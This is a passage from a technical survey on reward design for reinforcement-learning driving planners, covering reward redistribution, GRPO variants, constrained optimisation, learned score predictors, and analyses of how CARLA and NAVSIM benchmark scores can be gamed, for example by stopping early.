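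In every test, however, the final score was the sum of the robot's usual per-step rewards. A regression that treats the score as a sum was therefore the right model by construction, and RUDDER's ability to represent other scores brought no benefit. The paper leaves non-linear decomposition to future work.

### Redistribution after the sum assumption

Much of the recent work on redistribution concerns language models, which often receive one score for a complete answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides this score among tokens (words or parts of words) using a model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of a text. *RED* (2024) also turns the score into token-level rewards. It reports consistent improvements over training on the single score for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on question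 answering, summarisation and reducing harmful answers.

*RREDCoT* (2026) applies reward redistribution to the written reasoning of language models. It requires return equivalence, meaning that the redistributed rewards must add up to the original score. According to the paper, several variants of GRPO, a common training algorithm for such models, rescale the rewards without meeting this condition and so change which policy is best.

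Return equivalence is weaker than the assumption that a score is a sum of fixed rewards for states and actions. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so no two histories lead to the same state. Skalse and Abate's point about tree-shaped environments therefore applies, and per-step rewards can express any score for a finished answer. The only problem left for these methods is that the score arrives late. Their success is little evidence that they would work for driving, where a car's state normally leaves out most of its history.

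*EBaReT* (2025), a method for automated bidding in online advertising, shows another way to preserve a total. It groups steps into "bags" and divides each bag's reward in proportion to weights from a neural network:

reward for a step = total for the bag × (weight of the step / sum of the weights in the bag)

If a drive that scores 60 has two steps with weights of 2 and 1, the steps receive rewards of 40 and 20. In a drive that scores 30, the same two steps receive 20 and 10. The rewards always add up to the score, however non-linear it is, because each step's reward depends on the rest of the drive. But the rewards can be computed only after the drive is complete, so the method suits recorded data better than live driving.

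Earlier methods for learning rewards from human judgements treated a person's verdict on a trajectory as a sum of separate verdicts on its steps. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) dropped this assumption and let the reward for a step depend on earlier steps. On a range of tasks, its models recovered the true rewards accurately, and agents trained on the learned rewards performed well.

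The agent needs this memory too, or it can't act on it. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) builds on reward machines and gives the agent the current stage of the task along with its observations. Two stages, "no collision yet" and "collision", would be enough for the two-leg route. CARLA's full score depends on running totals, which a few stages can record only roughly.

All these methods still give the agent one number per step. The impossibility proofs apply fully to randomised return decomposition, whose rewards depend only on the current state and action. The history-dependent rewards can match trajectory-level scores, but not average-based ones such as DAI's.

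### Rewards written as programs

Another approach leaves the form of the reward open and searches through computer programs. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used genetic programming, which changes and recombines programs at random and keeps the better ones. Language models later made the changes less random. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, uses a language model to write several reward programs, trains an agent on each, keeps the program whose agent scores best, and uses the language model again to write variations on it.

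*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) argues that Eureka discards too much by keeping only one program. REvolve maintains 13 groups of programs. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, writes 16 new programs, either by changing one component of an existing program or by combining the best components of two. A new program stays in its group if its agent does at least as well as the group's average.

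People supply the fitness scores. In each round, ten volunteers each watched 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better driving. They also ticked boxes for what was good or bad about it, and GPT-4 received these comments along with the programs. Hazra and colleagues turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Driver A's expected share of wins against driver B is

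1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

and a rating rises or falls by 32 times the difference between the actual and the expected result.

The agents drove in AirSim, a simulator with a residential neighbourhood, for up to 1,000 steps. A collision or speeding ended the drive. After seven rounds, a new group of people compared the best driver from each method. The last column of the table follows from the ratings:

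| Driver | Elo rating | Expected wins against the expert-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 75% |
| REvolve | 1575 | 74% |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 | 68% |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 64% |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 52% |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | – |

REvolve was rated 11 points below the human driver, but that gap is too small to mean much, since one comparison between equally rated drivers moves each rating by 16 points. Its lead over the expert-written reward is more convincing, especially since Hazra and colleagues had tuned that reward's weights with an exhaustive search.

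Choosing the best of 112 trained agents could by itself produce a good driver, just as choosing among candidate policies could for LR4GPM. To test the reward separately, Hazra and colleagues took the best reward from each method and trained new agents from scratch in two other environments. In the first, which had similar traffic but different scenery, agents trained with REvolve's reward lasted an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 for Eureka's and 710 for the expert-written reward. REvolve's reward was therefore better, at least in similar traffic.

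In the second environment, which had more moving cars, REvolve's agents lasted 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver lasted all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the agents' vision sometimes missed oncoming cars. Yet the agents got 0.68 on the researchers' hand-written fitness score, close to the human's 0.75. That score mainly measures speed and closeness to the intended path, so it barely distinguishes a driver who fails early from one who finishes.

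The volunteers who compared videos could see clumsy driving, but they saw too little driving to tell whether a fairly good driver crashes too often. Seven rounds of 200 comparisons cover at most 31 hours of driving, or about 1,100 km at 10 metres per second. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk teenagers drive nearly twice that distance per crash.

Hazra and colleagues criticise Eureka for needing a fitness function, since anyone who could write a good one could arguably write a good reward. The history of driving rewards suggests otherwise, because CARLA's score is easy to calculate after a drive, but engineers have struggled to turn it into a reward that an agent can learn from. A benchmark score would be a natural fitness function for a program search, whether the score applies to single drives or to averages, because the search only has to compare finished agents.

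Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Each round of the driving experiment took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so seven rounds took about two weeks and 5,600 processor-hours. For this reason, Hazra and colleagues repeated each experiment only twice.

REvolve also produces a scalar per-step reward. Its prompt specifies a sum of components, each of which can be any function of the current state and action. The main restriction is the sum over time rather than the sum within a step, because a single component could multiply progress by penalties, as Jaeger and colleagues' reward does. No reward program can remove that restriction without access to the drive's history. If the program's inputs included the progress and infractions so far, a language model could write the telescoping reward for CARLA's score without evolution.

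### Learning to recognise a crash on video

Hand-written and machine-written rewards both need quantities such as speed and distance to the lane centre, which are available in a simulator but not in a video. *RELACS* (Çakar, Hamdan et al., 2025) trains a network that outputs a single reward for a short segment of driving video. The network resembles the learned predictors of the PDM score that some driving models use, but needs only the images.

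Earlier video rewards measured how well a model of normal driving predicted what happened next. Such a reward can be low even for a careful driver, because video of an unpredictable scene is also hard to predict. A network trained only on good driving also has no examples of bad driving, so Çakar and colleagues recorded counterfactual drives in CARLA, in which the car turns the wrong way or fails to brake, alongside drives by a competent driver. Their network learns to estimate infraction penalties, distance covered and the value of the current situation.

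On real driving videos from YouTube, the average rewards were:

| Video | RELACS | Vista | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driving | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Near crash | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Crash | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Vista and VIPER, the two prediction-based rewards, hardly respond to a crash. RELACS does, although it learned about crashes only in simulation. On held-out CARLA drives, its correlation with the true score was 0.80, compared with about 0.1 for the other two. It also detected progress in NAVSIM's recorded scenes, where its estimate of distance covered was 0.19 for a slowed-down version of the driving, 0.29 for the original and 0.38 for a sped-up version.

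However, the reward for bad driving is too high. CARLA segments with a true score below 0.2 received 0.37 on average. On the YouTube videos, a crash lowers the reward by 0.38 compared with expert driving, which is less than half the reward for one segment of good driving. If an agent added up these rewards and could continue after a crash, it would make up the loss within one extra segment. Çakar and colleagues do not report training an agent on the reward, so it is unknown whether agents would exploit this.

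RELACS assigns one reward to each segment instead of one to each state-action pair. The reward can reflect events within the segment, but not a collision before it. The sum of these rewards therefore cannot reproduce how an early collision scales down CARLA's score for the whole route.

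## Training driving models directly on the benchmark score

A reward for one segment of driving is enough if the benchmark scores only that segment. NAVSIM scores a single four-second path, so many planners from 2025 and 2026 use one-step episodes in which the scene is the state and the whole path is the action.

A planner that outputs a complete path takes only one step, so there is no sequence of rewards to add up or discount, and the PDM score itself can be the reward. The expected return is then the mean PDM score over scenes. Jaeger and colleagues' agent CaRL instead takes many small actions, and it needed a hand-written reward to link them to the score.

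The simulator can also score several paths from the same starting moment. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so any difference in score comes from the paths.

### Learning from a group of paths

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the training of language models, makes use of such comparisons. For each scene, the model samples a group of paths and the simulator scores them. The advantage of path i, which has score rᵢ, is

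(rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The algorithm makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits each update as PPO does. It uses the group's average in place of PPO's critic.

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, applied GRPO to a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that takes in camera images and outputs driving actions. Their model, NoRD, builds a path from eight half-second pieces, which it picks from a catalogue of 2,048. It first learned to imitate human drivers from about 80,000 examples, without the written reasoning that similar models train on. It then trained on the PDM score in groups of eight paths. (The reward also included small bonuses for output in the right format.)

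All eight pieces of a path get the same advantage, even if only one steered the car off the road. REINFORCE had a similar problem in Qian and colleagues' driving test and did poorly. NoRD has an easier task, since a path contains only eight choices and the model can already drive to some extent.

GRPO nevertheless raised the PDM score only from 76.66 to 77.18 out of 100. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation, raised it to 85.62. The following example shows why the division matters:

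| Scene | Scores of the eight paths | Standard deviation | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Four at 0.95, four at 0.93 | 0.01 | ±1 | ±0.01 |
| Hard | Four at 0.90, four at 0 | 0.45 | ±1 | ±0.45 |

Under GRPO, a difference of 0.02 in the easy scene counts as much as the difference between driving well and crashing in the hard one, whereas Dr. GRPO makes the hard scene count 45 times as much as the easy one.

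Most of NoRD's training scenes were hard. When Rawal and colleagues sampled eight paths per scene, the scores varied most in scenes that averaged between 0.2 and 0.65, such as sharp turns that the model sometimes managed but more often failed. During training with GRPO, the number of scenes in this range hardly changed, while the number averaging near 1 grew. Training with Dr. GRPO improved both.

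The subscores suggest that GRPO also taught the model something harmful:

| Training | No at-fault collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.5 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 71.6 |
| With GRPO | 91.9 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| With Dr. GRPO | 97.6 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 79.3 |

GRPO made the car faster but more likely to collide. In an easy scene, every path is safe and comfortable, so the scores differ only in progress. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, which is small, so a slight gain in progress becomes a large advantage. This may explain the faster and riskier driving.

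Dang, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveFine*, also leave out the division when they train on simulator scores. Their planner scores 90.7.

### Replacing the multiplied score with constraints

Removing the division does not help when all the paths in a group have the same score, because every advantage is then 0. According to *Adaptive-WAM* (2026), multiplied safety terms and subscores that have reached their limits produce many exact ties between different paths. For example, a path that clips the kerb with one corner and a path that drives into a building both score 0.

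Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that training on the extended PDM score could even lower it. They started from a model that imitates human drivers and trained it further on about 11,000 scenes. They tested it on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes with two stages. The first stage uses recorded scenes, and the second uses synthetic ones in which the car has to correct its course. Scores here run from 0 to 1, and the last three columns are first-stage subscores:

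| Training after imitation | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | No at-fault collisions | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| PPO on the score | 0.589 | 0.415 | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 |
| GRPO on an equally weighted sum | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
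| Constrained PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Constrained GRPO keeps the safety terms out of the main reward, a weighted average of progress, comfort and the other softer terms. It requires at least 99% of paths to avoid at-fault collisions, 99% to stay in the drivable area and 99% to keep to the correct direction of travel. Each requirement has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while fewer than 99% of paths meet the requirement and falls once enough do. The weights of the main reward and the requirements always add up to 1.

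In Girgis and colleagues' run, the weight on drivable-area compliance rose first, and compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. Collisions then became the main problem, and the weight on them rose sharply at around 2,500 steps.

This objective is average-based because it limits how often violations occur over many paths. Skalse and Abate proved that no single fixed reward can express such an objective in general. Constrained GRPO avoids this problem by changing the weights during training, much as Bai and colleagues' method does.

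If the algorithm adds up the weighted terms before standardising the total, a term that varies a lot within a group has more influence than its weight implies. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each term before adding them up. If one path in a group of eight leaves the road, its standardised value for the drivable area is −2.65, and the other seven each get +0.38. When the terms were added first, Constrained GRPO scored 0.743 and 0.436.

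Girgis and colleagues blame the multiplied penalties for the poor results of training on the score, because a single violation hides everything else about a path. Their GRPO runs also divided by the group's standard deviation, and they didn't include Dr. GRPO in the comparison, so the flaw that Rawal and colleagues found may explain part of the poor results. But PPO, which doesn't rely on a group's spread, also did worse than imitation when trained on the score and much better with constraints, which supports the explanation from Girgis and colleagues. Poor transfer from ordinary training scenes to difficult test scenes may also have contributed.

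The constraints reduced progress from 0.836 to 0.796. Constrained PPO was even slower, but it had fewer collisions and did better in the second stage, so GRPO is not clearly the better algorithm for this purpose.

### Networks that predict the score

NAVSIM's scorer needs a map and the future movements of other road users. A car on a real road cannot know those movements, so it cannot calculate the exact score before it drives. The score would help it choose a path, because models often produce better paths than the one they select. When the simulator picked the best of six NoRD paths in each scene, the PDM score rose from 85.6 to 92.4. A network that predicts the score from camera images can do part of this selection in the car.

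Hydra-MDP, an influential early planner of this kind, chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths. The simulator scores paths from the list in the training scenes, and a network learns to predict the subscores. This gives Hydra-MDP feedback on many alternatives to the human path, but it can only choose paths on the list, even if none suits the scene well. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it scores 86.5 with a small image network and 90.3 with a larger one.

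Newer planners generate candidate paths for each scene and then rank them. The ranking network can be separate from the planner. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that engineers can then retrain the network without changing the planner, and that any planner that exposes its candidate paths can benefit from it.

Most of these networks predict each subscore separately and then apply the benchmark's formula. This can go wrong for the same reason as putting average subscores into the formula. Suppose a path has a 40% chance of hitting a pedestrian who may step into the road, which would make both the collision and time-to-collision terms 0, and is otherwise perfect. The true expected score is 0.60, but the predicted subscores give 0.6 × (5 × 0.6 + 2 + 5)/12 = 0.50. A planner using this calculation would keep the car parked, which scores 0.583 if nothing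 happens. A planner using the true expected score would take the path, so in this case the error makes the car safer.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such errors by training the network on the total score as well as on its parts. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up weighted logarithms of the predicted terms. With equal weights, this sum ranks the paths in a scene exactly as the product of the terms does. But the weights are adjustable, and one of the terms is similarity to human driving, so the ranking can differ from the benchmark's.

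### Using predicted scores to improve the generator

A neural network's prediction of the score can also guide training. The simulator's score jumps when a path crosses the edge of the road, so it gives no useful gradient, while the prediction changes smoothly. But a generator that only maximises the prediction will find paths whose scores the network predicts wrongly.

Ang and colleagues use predictions more cautiously in CLOVER. The generator first learns to cover many different paths that the simulator scores well, in addition to the human one. Training then alternates between two phases:

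1. The scoring network learns the true subscores of the generator's current 64 paths per scene.
2. The generator moves towards good paths from a frozen copy of itself, selected with the scoring network's predictions, and a penalty keeps it from moving far.

The predictions do not have to be right everywhere. Let p be the share of high-scoring paths among all the generator's paths and q the share among the selected ones. If the generator moves a fraction α of the way towards the selected paths, with an error of at most η, the new share is at least

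p + α·(q − p) − η

In Ang and colleagues' data, 35.4% of all paths had a perfect score, compared with 69.7% of paths with a predicted score of at least 0.95. If the generator used this second group as targets and moved a fifth of the way towards them, the share of perfect paths would rise by 6.9 percentage points, minus the error.

Without the alternation, the PDM score fell below 10. As in LR4GPM, the predictions are reliable only for driving similar to the training data. Rao and colleagues also saw this in their planner, DriveSTA, which generates paths and then refines them. Each stage has its own scoring network, and each network chose better than the other among its own stage's paths.

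The exact score is available during training, so CLOVER could select its targets without any predictions. When Ang and colleagues tried this, it scored 93.9, compared with 94.5 for the full method. The full method uses predicted subscores and keeps every path that no other path matches or beats on all of them. These paths make different compromises between safety, progress and comfort, whereas the paths with the highest totals tend to be similar. Much of the benefit seems to come from this variety, because selecting by the true total while excluding near-duplicates scored 94.3.

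Li and colleagues' FlowR2A trains a generator to produce paths that match given scores, the reverse of the usual approach of predicting scores from paths. While driving, the planner gives the generator high scores as input. It uses separate subscores because a total of 0 could mean either that a path hits a car or that it leaves the road.

At first, setting a higher target for the total score made the driving worse, because the best-scoring paths often lie close to the point where the car would break a rule, and the generator sometimes went past it. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by describing safety at each moment of the path and adding a little noise to the progress and total scores during training. FlowR2A scores 90.0 with one path per scene and 92.8 when a scoring network chooses among 60 paths.

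DriveSTA uses the exact score to find better training examples. For each training scene, Rao and colleagues bent the human driver's path and changed its speed in thousands of ways, then had the simulator score each variant. About half of the variants had a perfect score and a third scored 0. After further checks, 2.6 million paths remained as training targets. In 55% of the scenes that had such targets, at least one target scored higher than the human driver's path, usually because it made more progress.

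With these additional targets, DriveSTA's generator nearly always produces an excellent path among its 64 initial candidates. The best candidate averages about 99.8, but the one the scoring network selects averages 94.8. For the strongest planners, choosing a path is now a bigger problem than generating one.

### Current results and the human reference

The table gives PDM scores on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. The human reference appears in Ang and colleagues' comparison.

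| Driver | Role of the score in training | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 94.8 |
| NoRD | Reward for Dr. GRPO | 85.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | Subscores to predict for fixed paths | 86.5 to 90.3 |
| DriveFine | Reward for GRPO without the division | 90.7 |
| FlowR2A | Subscores as instructions to the generator | 92.8 |
| CLOVER | Subscores to predict, and selection of targets | 94.5 |
| DriveSTA | The same | 95.1 |
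| DriveSTA with 129,000 synthetic scenes | The same | 95.6 |
| TerraTransfer++ | No direct use | 95.5 |

Several planners now score higher than the human drivers, but they are not safer. The humans lost points almost entirely on progress, where they averaged 87.5, and had perfect marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. The best version of DriveSTA averages 93.4 on progress but scores below the humans on all three safety terms. It leaves the drivable area in about 0.9% of scenes, or roughly 110 of the 12,146. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines whether gains in the score reflect better driving.

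Differences of a few tenths of a point between planners mean little. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test scenes, which favours their planner slightly. *S2Planner* notes that NAVSIM has no standard validation set for choosing among versions. The test scenes come from a limited number of drives. The 95% confidence interval for a 1.5-point difference between two versions of DriveSTA ran from 0.6 to 2.4 points.

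Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TerraTransfer++* that a planner can reach this level without a reward based on the benchmark. They used PPO to train a policy on a weighted sum of per-step terms for aims such as reaching goals, avoiding collisions and keeping the ride comfortable. The policy controlled every car in a simple simulator and covered more than 2.4 billion kilometres. The weights varied at random between cars and episodes, and the policy received each car's weights as an input, so a single policy learned many driving styles.

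A second model then learned to predict the policy's future path, and a third learned to do the same from camera images. The PDM score still had some influence, because the second model produced the camera model's training targets by generating 16 paths and keeping the best one for collisions, time to collision and progress, which are also the main parts of the score. Xiong and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that large-scale practice against other learning cars works, but weaker evidence that a weighted sum alone is enough.

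### What a four-second score leaves out

A path can have a perfect score and still lead to an unavoidable crash. Suppose a car ends its four-second path at 20 metres per second, 22 metres behind a stationary queue. It passes the time-to-collision test because it would travel only 20 metres in the next second. But even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give this final state a low value because of the coming crash, which the PDM score does not count.

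Recorded traffic causes a different error because the other cars do not react to the planner. If the planner moves into a gap that the human driver left open, the car behind does not slow down as it might on a real road. Xiong and colleagues point out that a planner trained on recorded drives never learns how others would have responded to its actions. For example, it cannot learn to negotiate a merge.

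The second version of NAVSIM partly addresses both problems. After the first four seconds, it tests the planner in prepared follow-up scenes that start from various positions. *Adaptive-WAM* explains that scenes starting close to where the first path ended count for more. Traffic in these follow-up scenes reacts to the car, according to *SimWAM* (2026). *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes how the benchmark averages the scores in each stage and multiplies the two averages, so 0.8 in the first stage and 0.7 in the second give 0.56. On Navhard, CLOVER scores 48.3 out of 100, DriveSTA 56.1 with the synthetic training scenes, and TerraTransfer++ 59.4.

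Scoring each path separately also doesn't reward a planner for sticking to its plan. CLOVER often switched between nearly equal paths from one moment to the next, and scored only 35.0 on the term for comfort across successive plans. Ang and colleagues raised this score to 75.5 by favouring paths close to those of a second planner that always produces a single path.

HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed streets, tests repeated planning more fully because each movement changes what the planner sees next. The best version of DriveSTA completed only 56% of the route on average over 345 episodes. Some of this shortfall comes from the simulator, since Xiong and colleagues found that in some of the hardest episodes, other vehicles hit the car whatever it does.

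The original problem returns over a longer drive because each four-second path becomes one step. A planner trained on CARLA's driving score would again need a memory of its progress and infractions so far.

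## Tests of whether the score measures good driving

A learned reward that perfectly reproduced a benchmark score would also reproduce the score's faults, and training directly on the score has the same problem. Version 2.0 of CARLA's driving score has a large fault of this kind.

### Stopping early to raise the driving score

Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10 km route. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, so finishing the route gives 100 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6. Stopping after 2 km gives 20 × 0.6² = 7.2, about twelve times as much.

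Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the general case. If L is the length of the route in kilometres, x the share that the car completes and I its average penalty factor per kilometre, the expected score is roughly

100 · x · I^(L·x)

This peaks at x = −1/(L·ln I), where the penalty has fallen to 1/e, or about 0.37. Stopping early therefore raises the score whenever finishing would push the penalty below 0.37. On a 10.3 km route, one collision with a vehicle every 5 km is enough to push it below that level.

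Zimmerlin and colleagues tried this with their own model, TransFuser++, which learns by imitating a rule-based driver. They estimated its I at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km. In practice they made the car stop after 1.5 km:

| TransFuser++ | Route completed | Average penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops after 1.5 km | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

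The score rose fivefold although the car drove no better. On the official test server, the best entry completed an average of only 18.1% of each route and scored 6.9. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all the high-scoring entries stopped early, by design or in effect.

They proposed multiplying route completion by I itself. The penalty then depends on how often the car commits infractions, not on how many it accumulates, so stopping does not reduce it. CARLA instead adopted the version 2.1 formula, which in the example gives 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping after 2 km.

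Under that formula, a car with a clean record can still score higher by stopping just before an unavoidable collision. The proposal from Zimmerlin and colleagues largely avoids this on long routes, but it also weakens the penalty for collisions. With the old factors, one collision with a vehicle on a 10 km route would lower the score only from 100 to 95. They suggest harsher factors, such as 0.12 instead of 0.6, which would lower the score to 81.

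### Planners before and after training on the PDM score

Faults in the PDM score are harder to find by arithmetic. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (September 2026) looks for them by comparing released planners before and after optimisation, which took a different form in different planners. ReCogDrive (in two sizes), Qwen-Drive and NoRD first imitate human drivers and then train by reinforcement learning. The second version of DiffusionDrive adds reinforcement learning to the first. GTRS-Dense switches from learning from expert examples to learning from scores. TOAD leaves the planner's network unchanged but searches for paths with a higher predicted score while driving.

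The paper checks each planner with measurements that have no direct effect on the PDM score. Direction compliance is lower when the car drives against traffic. Heading jitter adds up the changes in turning along the planned path, so a jagged path has a high value. The last column gives the largest distance between the planned path and the path the simulated car drives.

| Planner | PDM score | Direction compliance | Heading jitter (radians) | Gap between plan and drive (metres) |
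|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.1 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 1.16 → 1.11 |
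| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

(These are new runs of the released models, so NoRD's scores differ slightly from the ones its developers published.)

ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive gained about three to four points, but their planned paths became two to three times as jagged. NoRD improved on almost every measure. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve, and it can only build paths from a fixed catalogue of human driving.

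Direction compliance could fall because the PDM score gives it no weight. The paper isolates this effect with 42 pairs of paths that share a speed profile, one following the lane and the other shifted sideways into the wrong direction of travel. The wrong-way paths cover 8.8 metres against traffic on average, yet the mean scores differ by 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If direction were a multiplier, as it is in the extended PDM score, the difference would be 0.80.

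The comfort term counts toward the score, but only 410 of 291,504 evaluations failed it. One of its six checks can never fail, because the simulator's model of the car always outputs zero sideways acceleration. Pass-or-fail terms also create ties. The second version of DiffusionDrive chooses among 800 candidate paths, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates shared the top PDM score but differed in heading jitter.

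However, a threshold can hide a change that hardly matters. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Plan-R1, a planner tested on nuPlan, from 85.5 to 88.9, while its average peak forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed. NAVSIM's comfort limit for forward jerk is 4.13, so passengers might not notice the increase.

Another reason the score does not penalize jagged plans is that the scorer evaluates the path driven by a simulated controller, which smooths the plan. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak in planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's planned positions removed at least 70% of the jitter and changed the mean score by less than 0.01.

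Subscores can mislead too. NoRD's progress subscore rose by nine points although its planned speed fell slightly. A path that crashes or leaves the road gets no credit for progress, and the share of paths that avoided both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among those paths, progress stayed at about 85%, so the subscore rose because more paths were safe enough to earn credit.

### Gains that depend on how the car follows its plan

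A controller can smooth out a jagged plan before passengers feel it, so a poor plan does not necessarily mean poor driving. But the planner may then depend on that controller. *When the Score Becomes the Target* tests this in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The planner replans every half second for four seconds.

The paper runs each planner with two ways of following the plan. In one, a controller steers a simulated car, as in NAVSIM's scorer. In the other, called playback, the simulator moves the car exactly as planned. Everything else stays the same, and so does each planner's first plan. The table gives mean PDM scores from 0 to 1, before and after optimisation:

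| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Reinforcement learning helped ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive with a controller but harmed them with playback. Of 288 scenes, the number in which Qwen-Drive's car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with a controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

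The harm seems to come from repeated replanning. When Qwen-Drive had to keep its first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed its score by only 0.005. With replanning, most of its plans included slowing down, but each new plan tended to start at a higher speed than the previous one had set. Under playback, this raised the planned speed by an average of 2.2 metres per second at each update, compared with 0.6 under the controller. In one scene, chosen as an illustration, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second and left the road.

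The experiment shows that a higher PDM score can depend on one particular way of following the plan, and a real car's controller will differ from the simulated one. It doesn't prove that Qwen-Drive would drive worse on a real road. Playback is less realistic than simulating a controller, because a real car has a controller and cannot jump to a planned position and speed. The scenes were also ones in which another planner had failed, and the other road users did not react.

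NoRD and TOAD kept their gains in both cases, possibly because NoRD uses a catalogue of human movements and TOAD penalizes uncomfortable or unusual paths. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing those constraints.

NAVSIM's two-stage test adds follow-up scenes from new starting positions, and gains on it are also smaller than on the original score. After reinforcement learning, the combined scores of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive changed by less than 0.01, with no clear direction, while NoRD's rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

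### How well short tests predict longer drives

Open-loop tests score a plan made from recorded data, while in closed-loop tests the car's movements change what it encounters next. Closed-loop tests are slower and their results vary more between runs, so a short test that predicted those results would be useful.

The oldest open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. It predicts closed-loop results poorly, partly because a safe path can differ from the human's. *NAVSIM* compared the PDM score with a distance-based score for 151 planners on nuPlan. The PDM score tracked closed-loop results better for all five types of planner. However, *NAVSIM* warns that a high PDM score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving.

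*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compares a reduced version of the extended PDM score with nuPlan's closed-loop score across 83 planners. The correlation was 0.83 when the reduced score used only the recorded scenes, and 0.89 when it also used the follow-up scenes. The two-stage test therefore accounts for about 80% of the variance in the planners' closed-loop scores, up from about 70%.

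The PDM score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so both use much the same definition of good driving. A high correlation between them shows that a short test predicts a longer one under that definition, but it is not evidence about driving qualities that both scores leave out. The sample of planners also includes very simple ones that hold a constant speed or acceleration, which widens the range of ability and tends to raise the correlation.

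Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used a more independent comparison. They matched published NAVSIM results with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with reactive traffic. The correlations compare rankings:

| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
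| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

Distance from a recorded path had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score in a separate set of seven methods, which is not statistically significant. (A negative value is what one would expect, since a smaller distance should mean better driving.)

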